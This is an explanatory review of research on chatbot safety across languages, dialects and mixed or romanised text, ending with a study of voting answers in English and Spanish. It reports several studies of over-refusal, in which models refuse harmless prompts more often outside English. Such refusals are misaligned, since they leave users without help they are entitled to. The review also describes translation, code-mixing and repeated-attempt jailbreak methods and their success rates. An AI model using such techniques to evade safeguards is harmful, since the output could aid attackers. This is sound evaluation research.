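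The English results also cast doubt on that conclusion. English needed no translation, yet its rate rose by 15 percentage points when people replaced the script, compared with an average of 11.5 points for the four African languages. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from people being able to react to the replies. Testers also varied widely, with individual rates ranging from 37% to 74% in isiXhosa and from 29% to 79% in isiZulu.

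These rates come from small samples. The isiXhosa breakdown by model has nine conversations per chatbot, so one conversation changes a rate by 11 percentage points. The testers also judged whether their own attempts had succeeded.

Persistence still works on newer models in English. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) covers tests that the US Government Accountability Office ran that spring on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused some requests at first, but within 12 hours of testing they had supplied information that could help plan an attack. OpenAI said that its newer GPT-6 Astra generally refused more of the same requests, though nobody outside the company had verified this.

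### Jailbreaks that work better in some languages

Atil and colleagues also combined translation with two jailbreak methods that other researchers had published. One uses formal logic, and the other adds a fixed block of instructions to the request. They report that English was the safest language on average with plain requests but the least safe with the logic method.

The average hides a split between the open and commercial models. These are the rates of unsafe answers with the instruction method, on 200 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection:

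| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 47.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 72.5% | 81.0% | 60.0% |

The attack worked on the two small open models almost every time in English and somewhat less often in the other languages, perhaps because the models wrote those languages less well. The commercial models were more vulnerable outside English. Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt in English, where Atil and colleagues say it seemed to recognize the attack, but it gave unsafe answers to nearly half the requests in Swahili. So low-resource languages can still help an attacker against a strong model when combined with another technique, even when translation alone does almost nothing.

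Lemofouet and colleagues appear to cite this work as showing that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to both jailbreak methods. That is true of the two commercial models with the instruction method, but not of most of the four open models or of the average that Atil and colleagues emphasize.

### When English is the weak language

Some models also do worse in English on plain requests. Zhang and colleagues found this in 22 of the 61 configurations they tested, based on 1.9 million answers to the MultiJail prompts.

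A harmful response rate can't show why a model failed, because it mixes together the model, the prompt and the language. Zhang and colleagues separated them with a method from educational testing, where a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the model plays the pupil and the harmful prompt plays the question:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

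P(safe) is the chance that a configuration responds safely to a given prompt in a given language. The terms are:

- **θ** is how safe the configuration is in general, whatever the language.
- **δ** is how much safer or less safe that configuration is in this particular language.
- **β** is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in any language.
- **γ** is how much harder the language makes things in general.
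- **τ** is how much harder this prompt becomes in this language, beyond what β and γ account for.
- **α** is how sharply the outcome depends on the difference between the two brackets.
- **σ** is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers get closer to 100%.

English is the baseline, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a configuration has a θ of 3, a prompt about car theft has a β of 1, and α is 1. In English, the difference between θ and β is 2, which gives an 88% chance of a safe answer. If γ is 0.5 for Swahili, the chance falls to 82%. If the prompt also has a τ of 1 in Swahili, it falls to 62%. If the configuration also has a δ of 2 in Swahili, the chance rises to 92%, which is higher than in English. A model is less likely to answer a given prompt safely in English than in another language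 whenever its δ for that language exceeds γ plus τ.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the formula predicted the safety of answers not used to fit it. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen safe answer a higher predicted safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The formula scored 0.94, while predicting from the language alone scored 0.53. When they left one language out of the fitting, the formula still scored 0.875 on that language, presumably because it also used information about the models and prompts.

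In this study, knowing that a message was in Swahili barely helped predict whether the answer would be safe unless you also knew the request and the model. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict a chatbot's behaviour in an untested language. The method was worse at predicting the behaviour of a new family of models. Looking up how often other models had failed on the same prompt in the same language scored 0.863, against 0.834 for the method.

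The prompts limit what the study can show about harm. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful each of the 315 prompts was, and it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One of these is a question about how to stop criminals from using your credit card details online. A model gets as much credit for safety for refusing this question as for refusing to explain how to steal the card.

### Requests that were safe in English

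*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports the largest recent figures, from tests of ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For requests that a model had answered safely in English, Migone counted how often the same model gave an unsafe answer in another language. This bypass rate averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model.

Migone has a commercial interest in the subject. Welo Data (2026) describes him as its vice-president of research and innovation. The company is a division of Welocalize that provides multilingual training data, according to MultiLingual's *Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer Across Languages*, and it also offers to evaluate clients' models. Such a company benefits when developers worry about low-resource languages, so an independent replication would be useful.

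The models in Migone's preprint are probably older than its date suggests. Welo Data (2025) had already announced a study of safety across languages in November 2025, and its page about that study has the same main title as the preprint. MultiLingual describes the Welo Data study as covering ten models, 79 languages and 210,000 model-prompt pairs. If the two are the same study, the preprint's results describe models from 2025 or earlier.

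Counting only requests that got a safe answer in English is meant to leave out those a model would answer harmfully in any language. But it also makes the bypass rate hard to compare with ordinary harmful response rates. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 30% of requests at random, whatever the language. Of the requests it answered safely in English, it would answer 30% harmfully in Yoruba, so the bypass rate would be 30% even though changing the language made no difference.

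Real models are less random than that, because they almost always refuse some requests and often answer others. If half the requests never got a harmful answer and the other half got one 60% of the time, the same calculation would give a bypass rate of 17%. One way to measure how much of a bypass rate comes from the language is to make each request twice in English and count how often a harmful answer follows a safe one. Only the excess over that rate would be due to translation.

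The bypass rate also counts changes in only one direction. It leaves out requests that got a harmful answer in English and a refusal in Khmer. Some of Zhang and colleagues' 22 configurations that did worst in English could therefore still have a substantial bypass rate, and a reader who saw only that rate would wrongly conclude that they were safest in English.

Migone himself reports another problem. He calculated the models' bypass rates from the same answers using three conditioning methods that are supposed to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method. This ranking is therefore not a reliable basis for a buyer to choose between two models.

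He found that bypasses were concentrated in certain language families and that the pattern was similar across models. But translation had also tended to break down in those languages, so he couldn't attribute the shared pattern to the languages themselves. Differences in how the models handled the languages remained statistically significant after every control he tried, which is better evidence that models vary in how far their safeguards extend.

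### One model, two sets of results

Two teams tested Llama 3.1 8B on plain requests from HarmBench and got very different results. One was Atil and colleagues. The other published *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). These are the rates of unsafe answers:

| Language | Atil and colleagues | *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Swahili | 45.0% | 10.7% |
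| Bengali | 54.0% | 10.7% |

Both teams found more unsafe answers outside English, but one found about five times as many in Bengali as the other. They tested the same model, so progress from one generation to the next can't explain the difference. The teams used different selections of prompts (200 and 75) and different graders. Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o, while the other team used a small classifier that can run on a laptop.

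The second team compares its average outside English, 9.3%, with the 79% that Yong and colleagues reported, and suggests that two more years of safety training explain the drop. But the 9.3% is the success rate for one attempt in one language on a small Meta model, while the 79% is the rate of succeeding in at least one of four languages on GPT-4. Success rates for single languages on GPT-4 and its successor did drop, but this comparison greatly exaggerates the change.

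Grading alone can produce a gap of this size or larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the translation attack on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests and the four low-resource languages from the 2023 study. They scored the results in three ways:

| Grader | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases | 96.0% |
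| Trained classifier | A program scores the answer as risky | 62.7% |
| Language model | The answer doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | 2.7% |

Translation ranked first among eight kinds of attack when answers were graded by keyword matching and last when the language model graded them. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers from one of the models that the classifier had scored, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Because such an answer contains no refusal, a grader that only looks for refusals counts it as a success. Yong and colleagues had classed answers like these as unclear.

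The true rate may not be 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check their strict grader against human judgments, and graders can make more mistakes in some languages than in others. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a model's labels for answers in lower-resource languages matched the labels for English translations of the same answers only 72% to 95% of the time.

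A fall in refusals can also overstate the harm. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) covers two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One model refused 94% of harmful requests in English and 74% in Turkish, but a separate score for how specific and convincing its harmful answers were rose only from 1.5 to 8.0, presumably out of 100. The other model refused harmful requests about as often in every language, but it refused 13% to 24% of harmless requests in the other languages, compared with 6% in English.

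### Repeated attempts

The chance of getting past a refusal also rises with the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a method that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. Trying four languages, as in the 79% figure, adds attempts, and so does asking the same question again in English.

Llama 2, an older Meta model, refused all 50 requests when asked once in plain English. When each request was sent 100 times with the wording unchanged, a strict grader found at least one successful answer to half of them. So any study that allows an attacker several attempts in other languages should allow the same number in English. Otherwise, some of the effect of trying again will be mistaken for an effect of the language.

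Yong et al. and Atil et al. set the models to always pick the most likely next word. This makes the results easier to reproduce but can miss requests that would sometimes get a harmful answer in normal use. Zhang et al. tried each prompt ten times, which can catch many of these cases.

### Different requests and translations

The results also depend heavily on which requests are tested. With plain requests, GPT-4o's highest rate of unsafe answers in any language was 0.8% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. AdvBench has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained later models to refuse requests like those in it, which would account for part of the fall in unsafe answers since then. At the other extreme, Marx and Dunaiski used only multi-message conversations that had already gotten past at least one model's refusals.

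Translation errors can push a result either way, by garbling the answer or by hiding the harm from the safeguard. Translation quality explained little of the language gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured, but Marx and Dunaiski found that it mattered a great deal. Both findings may be right, because Zhang and colleagues mostly compared prompts within one language and sent single messages, whereas a script of several messages gives translation more chances to go wrong.

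### What holds for current models

Leading commercial chatbots now seldom give a harmful answer to a single blunt request translated into a language with tens of millions of speakers. The evidence is fairly good, since Atil and colleagues and Marx and Dunaiski both found this, using different prompts and languages. Migone's higher figures don't clearly contradict it, because he counted something different.

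There is less evidence on models released in 2026. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on harmful prompts with parts translated into Spanish or Chinese, and the model refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the prompts in every arrangement. Spanish and Chinese are high-resource languages, so the result can't be extended to low-resource ones.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested less common languages on eight leading open models. These are the success rates of their translated attacks on five of the models, in five of the languages:

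| Language | Qwen 27B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 31B | Llama 70B | Olmo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 24.4% |
| Amharic | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Armenian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 6.2% | 9.6% |
| Belarusian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 26.8% |
| Bengali | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 15.5% |

Results vary more between models than between languages, and no language is weakest for every model. Llama does worse in Amharic than in Belarusian, while Olmo does worse in Belarusian. Neuwinger and colleagues attribute the near-zero rates of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, to broad refusal, since it also refused many harmless requests in every language.

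These are all open models, and none of the studies tested the flagship commercial models of late 2026 in a language as rare as isiZulu.

Even if a request rarely works in any one language, an attacker can also try many. If a request had a 2% chance of working in each of Migone's 78 low-resource languages, and the chances were independent, it would work in at least one of them 79% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a model that recognizes a request as harmful in Swahili is more likely to recognize it in Amharic too. Someone who sent the same request in dozens of languages might also attract the company's attention. One of the four companies in the US government tests suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

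## What happens with dialects, mixed languages and unusual spelling?

Most translation studies test only the standard written form of each language, which is what translation programs produce, but people often write differently. Someone in Casablanca might ask a chatbot a question in Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in newspapers and schools, or in Moroccan Arabic, which has its own vocabulary and grammar. They might type Moroccan Arabic in Latin letters, add some French, and spell words as they sound. A log sorted by language would list all of these messages as Arabic, unless the software mistook some for another language.

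English input varies too. Singaporeans write Singlish, and many Black Americans write African American English, a social dialect, which is tied to a community more than to a place. Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its words from English but has its own grammar. People across South Asia commonly type their languages in Latin letters online, a practice linguists call romanisation.

### Why the crowd's record misses them

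A prober who tests a chatbot in Arabic without speaking it will probably use a translation tool, which usually returns Standard Arabic. A prober who speaks Moroccan Arabic may still paste a popular jailbreak that somebody else wrote in standard English. If a failure turns up in dialect, most readers of an English-language forum can't recognize it. These are guesses about people's habits, but they suggest that a language can look well tested when people have tested only one form of it.

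As with the neglected languages, a thousand attempts in Arabic without a failure would be weak evidence about Moroccan Arabic if only ten of them were in that dialect.

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 papers and had to count regional varieties as one language, because some papers didn't specify which variety they had tested. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe et al., 2026) says that safety research relies on formal web writing and leaves out social media and messaging apps, where people write a great deal of Hausa and Javanese.

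### IndicSafe: the same prompts in twelve languages

Safety can vary a lot even between standard languages. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages with over 1.2 billion speakers. They wrote 500 English prompts, 125 of them harmless, on topics such as caste, religion, health and politics. Native speakers translated the prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The translators used each language's own script and a formal or neutral style unless the context called for something else, so the results cover no romanised text and little informal writing.

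For a given model and prompt, all 12 translations got the same label only 12.8% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe this as identical prompts getting different verdicts in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes, but a prompt counts as a disagreement if even one of its 12 labels differs from the rest. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often switching between two particular languages, such as Hindi and Tamil, changes the verdict.

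The figure therefore falls as researchers add languages, even if the model is no less consistent. Suppose each prompt has a usual label, which it gets in any one language 84.3% of the time, independently of the others:

| Number of languages | Chance that all get the usual label |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 6 | 36% |
| 12 | 13% |
| 24 | 2% |

A model that gives its usual kind of answer in five languages out of six would therefore produce roughly the IndicSafe result. Results in different languages aren't independent, since a clear-cut prompt may get the same label in all of them and a borderline one may vary a lot, but the general pattern holds. By a looser measure, whether most languages agreed, the figure for harmful prompts was 63.3%.

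Some of the disagreement also comes from the grading. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 400 answers and found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had labelled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labelled unsafe, a 12% error rate. If a judge made random errors at that rate, 12 answers that deserved the same label would all receive it only 22% of the time. GPT-4o's instructions also allowed it to label an appropriate refusal as either "safe" or "refusal", so two identical refusals could count as a disagreement. A useful baseline would be to send the Hindi prompt 12 times and see how often all 12 labels match.

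The share of safe answers also varied between languages. The abstract of *IndicSafe* puts this variation above 17%, but the highest figure in its breakdown by model is 14%, for Cohere's Command A. These figures appear to be standard deviations, which measure how far the rates for individual languages typically lie from a model's average. Qwen 1.5, a small model from Alibaba, varied least, at 4%, because it rarely gave safe answers in any language, averaging under 5%.

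Models generally did better in Hindi and Marathi than in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, where they more often refused or gave vague, contradictory or incomplete answers.

### Missed harm and over-refusal

A disagreement between languages can mean that a model gave a harmful answer in one of them or that it refused a reasonable question. These are the results for four of the ten models, across all languages and prompts:

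| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |

The unsafe column is higher than the rate of harmful responses because GPT-4o was also told to label factually incorrect answers unsafe. The refusal column includes both proper refusals of harmful prompts and needless refusals of harmless ones.

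Models refused between 4% and 9% of the 125 harmless prompts overall, but Mistral refused 61.6% of them (77) in Punjabi. Mistral also gave unsafe answers to nearly half of all prompts, and training it to refuse more would worsen its refusal of harmless ones. Only 5% of Llama 4's answers were unsafe, but it refused 23.2% of the harmless prompts in Telugu.

Over-refusal may be a more consistent problem than under-refusal. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared refusals in Indian languages with refusals in English. In all 20 comparisons, models refused harmless prompts more often in the Indian language. The size of the increase is uncertain because they seldom refused these prompts in English (1.5% to 2.8% of the time, depending on the model). For harmful prompts, only ten of the 20 comparisons showed a significant difference, and those went both ways.

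Models sometimes refuse prompts because they don't understand them. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that one model, before any extra training, refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless ones, and it often didn't engage with the Hausa at all.

People who probe chatbots seldom look for needless refusals, and ordinary users may not recognize one. Someone who asks in Punjabi how to bring down a child's fever and gets a refusal may conclude that the chatbot handles Punjabi poorly.

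An example in *IndicSafe* shows how easily the two failures get confused. Answers to a question about whether one caste is superior were labelled "unsafe" in English and Hindi, but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. The labels describe the answers, so the English and Hindi answers were worse. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri nonetheless infer that users can get round safety controls by switching languages.

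### Dialects of English

A chatbot can also treat people differently because of how they write. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed this by adapting a method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. They gave language models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English, and compared the adjectives the models associated with the writers.

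According to the summary in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), the models described writers of African American English with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The adjectives were more favourable when the researchers named the race outright. Larger models were no better, and training on human feedback widened the gap because it suppressed openly racist descriptions but left the associations with dialect in place.

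A tester who asks a chatbot what it thinks of Black people would therefore get a reassuring answer. The harm would come when, say, an employer uses a model to screen written job applications. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), a follow-up, found more bias when models rated the two versions of a tweet together than when they rated them one at a time. An employer comparing two applicants might have a model judge them together in the same way.

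Dialect also affects refusals. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two small open models 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. They wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish. In other runs, they used standard English but had the user say he was Black, Singaporean or white.

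The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, and almost never when the instruction was in either dialect. Their responses to dialect instructions were also closer to the original Wikipedia text and more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías call the drop in refusals a "dialect jailbreak", but most requests to complete an encyclopedia sentence deserve an answer, so the dialect writers were arguably better served. The result shows that these models' refusals depend heavily on wording, but not that a dialect would get a harmful request past them.

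The dialect test was also narrow. The researchers drafted one instruction per dialect with a language model's help and checked it against linguists' descriptions, but they left the sentence to be completed in standard English. Some of the effect may come from the particular wording of the instructions.

Toxic-language detectors tend to err the other way, flagging African American English as more toxic than standard English with the same meaning, as *From a River in Gilead* notes in its review of earlier work. A chatbot could therefore refuse someone writing in dialect less often while its filter blocks them more often. Lucas and colleagues also cite a study of 50 English dialects in which detection of harmful content became substantially less accurate.

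A shortage of text may be part of the cause. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, partly because automatic quality and toxicity filters remove it. Most of that range is below the 0.1% threshold researchers use for low-resource languages, although English as a whole is the best-resourced language.

### Arabic dialects and Nigerian Pidgin

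Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, isolated the effect of dialect by translating 8,270 harmful prompts from Standard Arabic into five regional varieties and comparing the answers. They tested three models built for Arabic. These are the harmful response rates, averaged over 11 kinds of harm and counting borderline answers as harmful:

| Model | Standard Arabic | Average of five dialects | Worst dialect |
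|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% | 8.3% (Moroccan) |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | 13.6% (Lebanese) |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% | 26.6% (Lebanese) |

The average change was small for all three models, and for ALLaM it was indistinguishable from zero. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of dialect. But some categories changed more than the averages. ALLaM's rate for intellectual property rose from 22.9% in Standard Arabic to 40.4% in Moroccan, while its rate for weapons of mass destruction fell from 19.5% to an average of 11.4% across the dialects.

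A language model produced the dialect versions, and the native-speaker check covered only 120 Egyptian ones. If the translations stayed too close to Standard Arabic, the study would understate the effect of real dialect. The rates also depend on the grader. Across all the varieties, one safety filter rated 19.8% of Karnak's answers harmful and another rated 0.8%. The second filter caught only 6.7% of the answers that people judged unsafe, so it would give Arabic speakers almost no protection.

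*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares English with Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba on six models. These are the harmful response rates:

| Kind of request | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 27% | 27% | 12% |
| Political manipulation | 29% | 27% | 17% |
| Hate and abuse | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| Cultural stereotypes | 26% | 44% | 26% |

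The models understood Pidgin nearly as well as English and refused requests for harmful instructions equally often in both (52%), but their refusal rates differed for stereotypes. Perhaps the models recognize a request for a weapon in either language but miss a slur or insinuation that a Nigerian reader would catch. The low refusal rates in Yoruba mostly reflect poor comprehension.

### Mixed languages and romanised text

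Code-switched text is harder to study because researchers often have to manufacture it. *BanglaShield* (2026), a set of test prompts in Bangla (Bengali), has three versions of each prompt: one in Bengali script, one in Latin letters, and one with words from English, Hindi or Urdu swapped in. The wording stays nearly the same, so any difference in results should come from the form. The researchers acknowledge that swapping words doesn't reproduce the grammar of natural code-switching, in which people change languages at some points in a sentence and not others.

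*Going PLACES* (2026) used mixed-language prompts that people wrote for a project testing image generators in the Global South. The researchers translated the non-English parts into English and ran both versions through safety filters. In 2.13% of cases, a filter flagged the English version but passed the mixed one. These cases may make up a larger share of the harmful prompts, which the filters are meant to catch.

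Mixing languages can also reduce harm. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) reports that open models produced fewer stereotypes in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, than in single languages. The researchers suggest that models have seen too little Hinglish, which has no standard spelling, to learn the stereotypes in it. If so, people who write in Hinglish probably get worse answers to ordinary questions.

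### Deliberate evasion

Attackers can mix languages or use unusual spelling on purpose. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of research on code-switching, reports that models often comply with harmful requests in mixed languages that they would refuse in English. Attacks succeed more often when they mix more languages, particularly low-resource ones. According to the survey, this is because mixing weakens defences that depend on recognizing certain words, and irregular romanised spelling can do the same.

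*IndicJR* (2026) found the opposite for romanised text in one setting, where the model had to answer in a fixed format. Writing jailbreak prompts in Latin letters lowered their average success rate across 12 models in all 12 South Asian languages tested, by 23 percentage points in Tamil and 43 in Urdu.

Both findings could be right, because an unusual form can hide a harmful request from the safeguards but also make it harder for the model to understand. As with low-resource languages, the protection that comes from poor understanding should fade as models improve.

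### Do models now handle informal text well?

Chatbots usually cope with misspelled messages, and the best evidence that dialects, mixed languages and unusual spelling no longer matter comes from Arabic. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write prompts in Standard Arabic and five dialects. They sent 500 harmful prompts to seven models, whose rates of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at 0.6%.

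The model judge agreed with a human on only 78% of the answers checked and tended to miss unsafe ones. Even if it missed two-thirds of them, the true rates of unsafe answers for Qwen3.6-plus and Sonnet 4.6 would still be below 2%. A weakness in a single dialect is harder to rule out. If the 500 prompts had the same mix as the full dataset, about half were in Standard Arabic and about 50 in Moroccan, so a problem confined to Moroccan would barely change the overall rate.

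Filters for harmful content show signs of handling some dialects worse than others. Zaghouani and colleagues trained a classifier on their dataset and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the classifier misses harm or raises false alarms. It scored 0.85 on Moroccan Arabic and at least 0.95 on every other variety. The researchers had more Moroccan examples than Algerian or Palestinian ones, so they suspect that the underlying model was pretrained on too little North African Arabic.

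There is fairly good evidence that current models refuse harmful requests in informal text for several Arabic dialects. In Nigerian Pidgin, models appear to do about as well as in English, except on stereotypes. For African American English and Singlish, the evidence comes from small open models and mostly harmless material. For romanised South Asian languages, the fall in jailbreaks may be due to models understanding the text poorly. None of these studies tests the misspelled standard English that hurried or less literate users type.

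They also provide little evidence about people who want help rather than a harmful answer. Abdelnasser and colleagues left unqualified medical, legal and financial advice out of *SalamahBench* because automatic graders couldn't reliably check whether an answer included a proper warning to see a professional. A model could therefore do well on all 8,270 prompts in Moroccan Arabic and still give a Moroccan parent the wrong dose of paracetamol.

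## Do chatbots fail more on unusual subjects and local circumstances?

Even a parent who writes perfect standard English can get a wrong dose from a chatbot if the answer depends on something local, such as the strength of the syrup sold in that country's pharmacies. The same can happen with questions about the cause of a fever found in one river valley, how to claim a widow's pension in Malta, or a war that newspapers cover mainly in one language. People who probe chatbots for fun have little reason to ask such questions and usually couldn't tell whether the answers were right, but someone who does ask may act on the reply the same day.

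People with few alternatives may ask the most of a chatbot. In *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) describe interviews with 56 experts and professionals across 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. Interviewees in the Global South tended to give the models more ambitious work than their more cautious counterparts in richer countries. Where institutions were overstretched, the models had begun to stand in for lawyers, teachers and journalists. The interviews did not measure how often the models were wrong.

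### Facts that few documents mention

Language models learn facts mostly through repetition in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each quiz question, they used software that recognizes people, places and things in text to count the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. Models did better on questions with more such documents. Many documents mention both France and Paris, but only a handful may mention both a small island's tenancy law and its notice period.

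Researchers call these thinly documented facts long-tail knowledge. Mallen and colleagues found a similar result with PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. *CoLoTa* (2025), a set of questions that tests reasoning about obscure subjects, credits Kandpal's team with showing that the link is causal as well as correlational.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that larger models learned more rare facts, but they estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents in the training text. Retrieval, which means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question, was more promising. Chatbots that search the web now do this routinely.

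A fact can also be rare because it is new. After a rule changes, most documents about it still describe the old version, perhaps for years.

### Voting rules in ten American states

Voting rules are local, change often and matter a great deal to the person asking. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organisation, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. They collected the 2,400 answers in June 2026 with web search switched on.

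Fifteen of the 20 questions were ones a voter might ask, such as how to vote by mail or what happens if you forget your ID. The researchers used official sources to write a complete, correct answer to each, and analysts graded the chatbots against it. An accurate but incomplete answer lost marks if following it could cause a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

By that standard, 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete. ISD's summary calls this a decline of "16 percent", but it is 16 percentage points, or more than a fifth of the English score. (One passage gives 14 points, which doesn't match the other figures.) Every chatbot did worse in Spanish:

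| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Fall in Spanish (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | over 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | over 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | over 20 |

Spanish text is plentiful on the web, so a shortage of it can't fully explain the 16-point gap between the English and Spanish answers. Wrong or outdated answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, which accounts for about six of those points. The rest came from omissions, where the Spanish answer had the main point right but left out a detail such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones and cited a similar mix of sources.

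With 900 answers to voter questions in each language, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Comparisons within one state are much less reliable, because each chatbot's score for a state covers only 30 answers and the researchers asked each question once. They also picked states with recent changes or disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for the country as a whole. The researchers tested five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack election safeguards that the companies add to their consumer apps.

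The other five questions for each state were leading ones about disputed claims, such as whether voting machines can be hacked. The chatbots rejected the false or misleading claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. These questions are much closer to what a prober would try, and journalists have been fact-checking such claims for years. A prober trying to get a chatbot to endorse a story about election fraud would rarely have succeeded in either language, but a Spanish speaker with a practical question about voting got an incomplete, outdated or wrong answer 45% of the time.

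### What web search leaves unsolved

Accuracy seems to have improved. Fortune (2024) reported a test by two news organisations, Proof News and Factchequeado, in which more than half of the chatbots' Spanish answers about that year's election contained incorrect information, compared with 43% in English. ISD found far lower rates of wrong or outdated answers, but the questions and grading differed too much for a direct comparison. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms, also found improving accuracy alongside incomplete and inconsistent answers.

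Search only helps if the chatbot uses it. In ISD's test, chatbots answered some voter questions without citing sources. A third of those answers were complete, and among the ones in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the chatbots probably hadn't searched for these answers. These results don't isolate the effect of search, since weaker models may also search less.

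A search can also turn up an old page. In Arizona, no chatbot got more than 70% of its answers fully right, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. When strong and weak chatbots do similarly badly, the most likely cause is the material they all draw on, and ISD suspects that current information about Arizona was hard to find. In North Carolina, scores ranged from 27% to 87%, which suggests differences between the chatbots themselves.

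A chatbot that can state a fact when asked directly may still leave it out when a user needs it. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits from an identity document on the ballot envelope, but in 2026 officials can still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check. Testing a chatbot with one narrow question per rule would therefore overstate how well it informs voters who don't know the rule exists.

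Larger models probably help, if cost per answer is a rough guide to size. GPT-5.5's answers cost about ten times as much as DeepSeek's and were complete 86% of the time across both languages, compared with 51% for DeepSeek's. But GPT-5.5 reached only 70% in Arizona. The gap has narrowed for people who use the best chatbots in English, but it hasn't closed.

American elections are not a hard test for chatbots, because officials, charities and reporters write about them constantly. De la Fuente and colleagues expect chatbots to be less reliable on civic matters that get less coverage. A small country's disability benefit would be one example.

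### A war in English and in Persian

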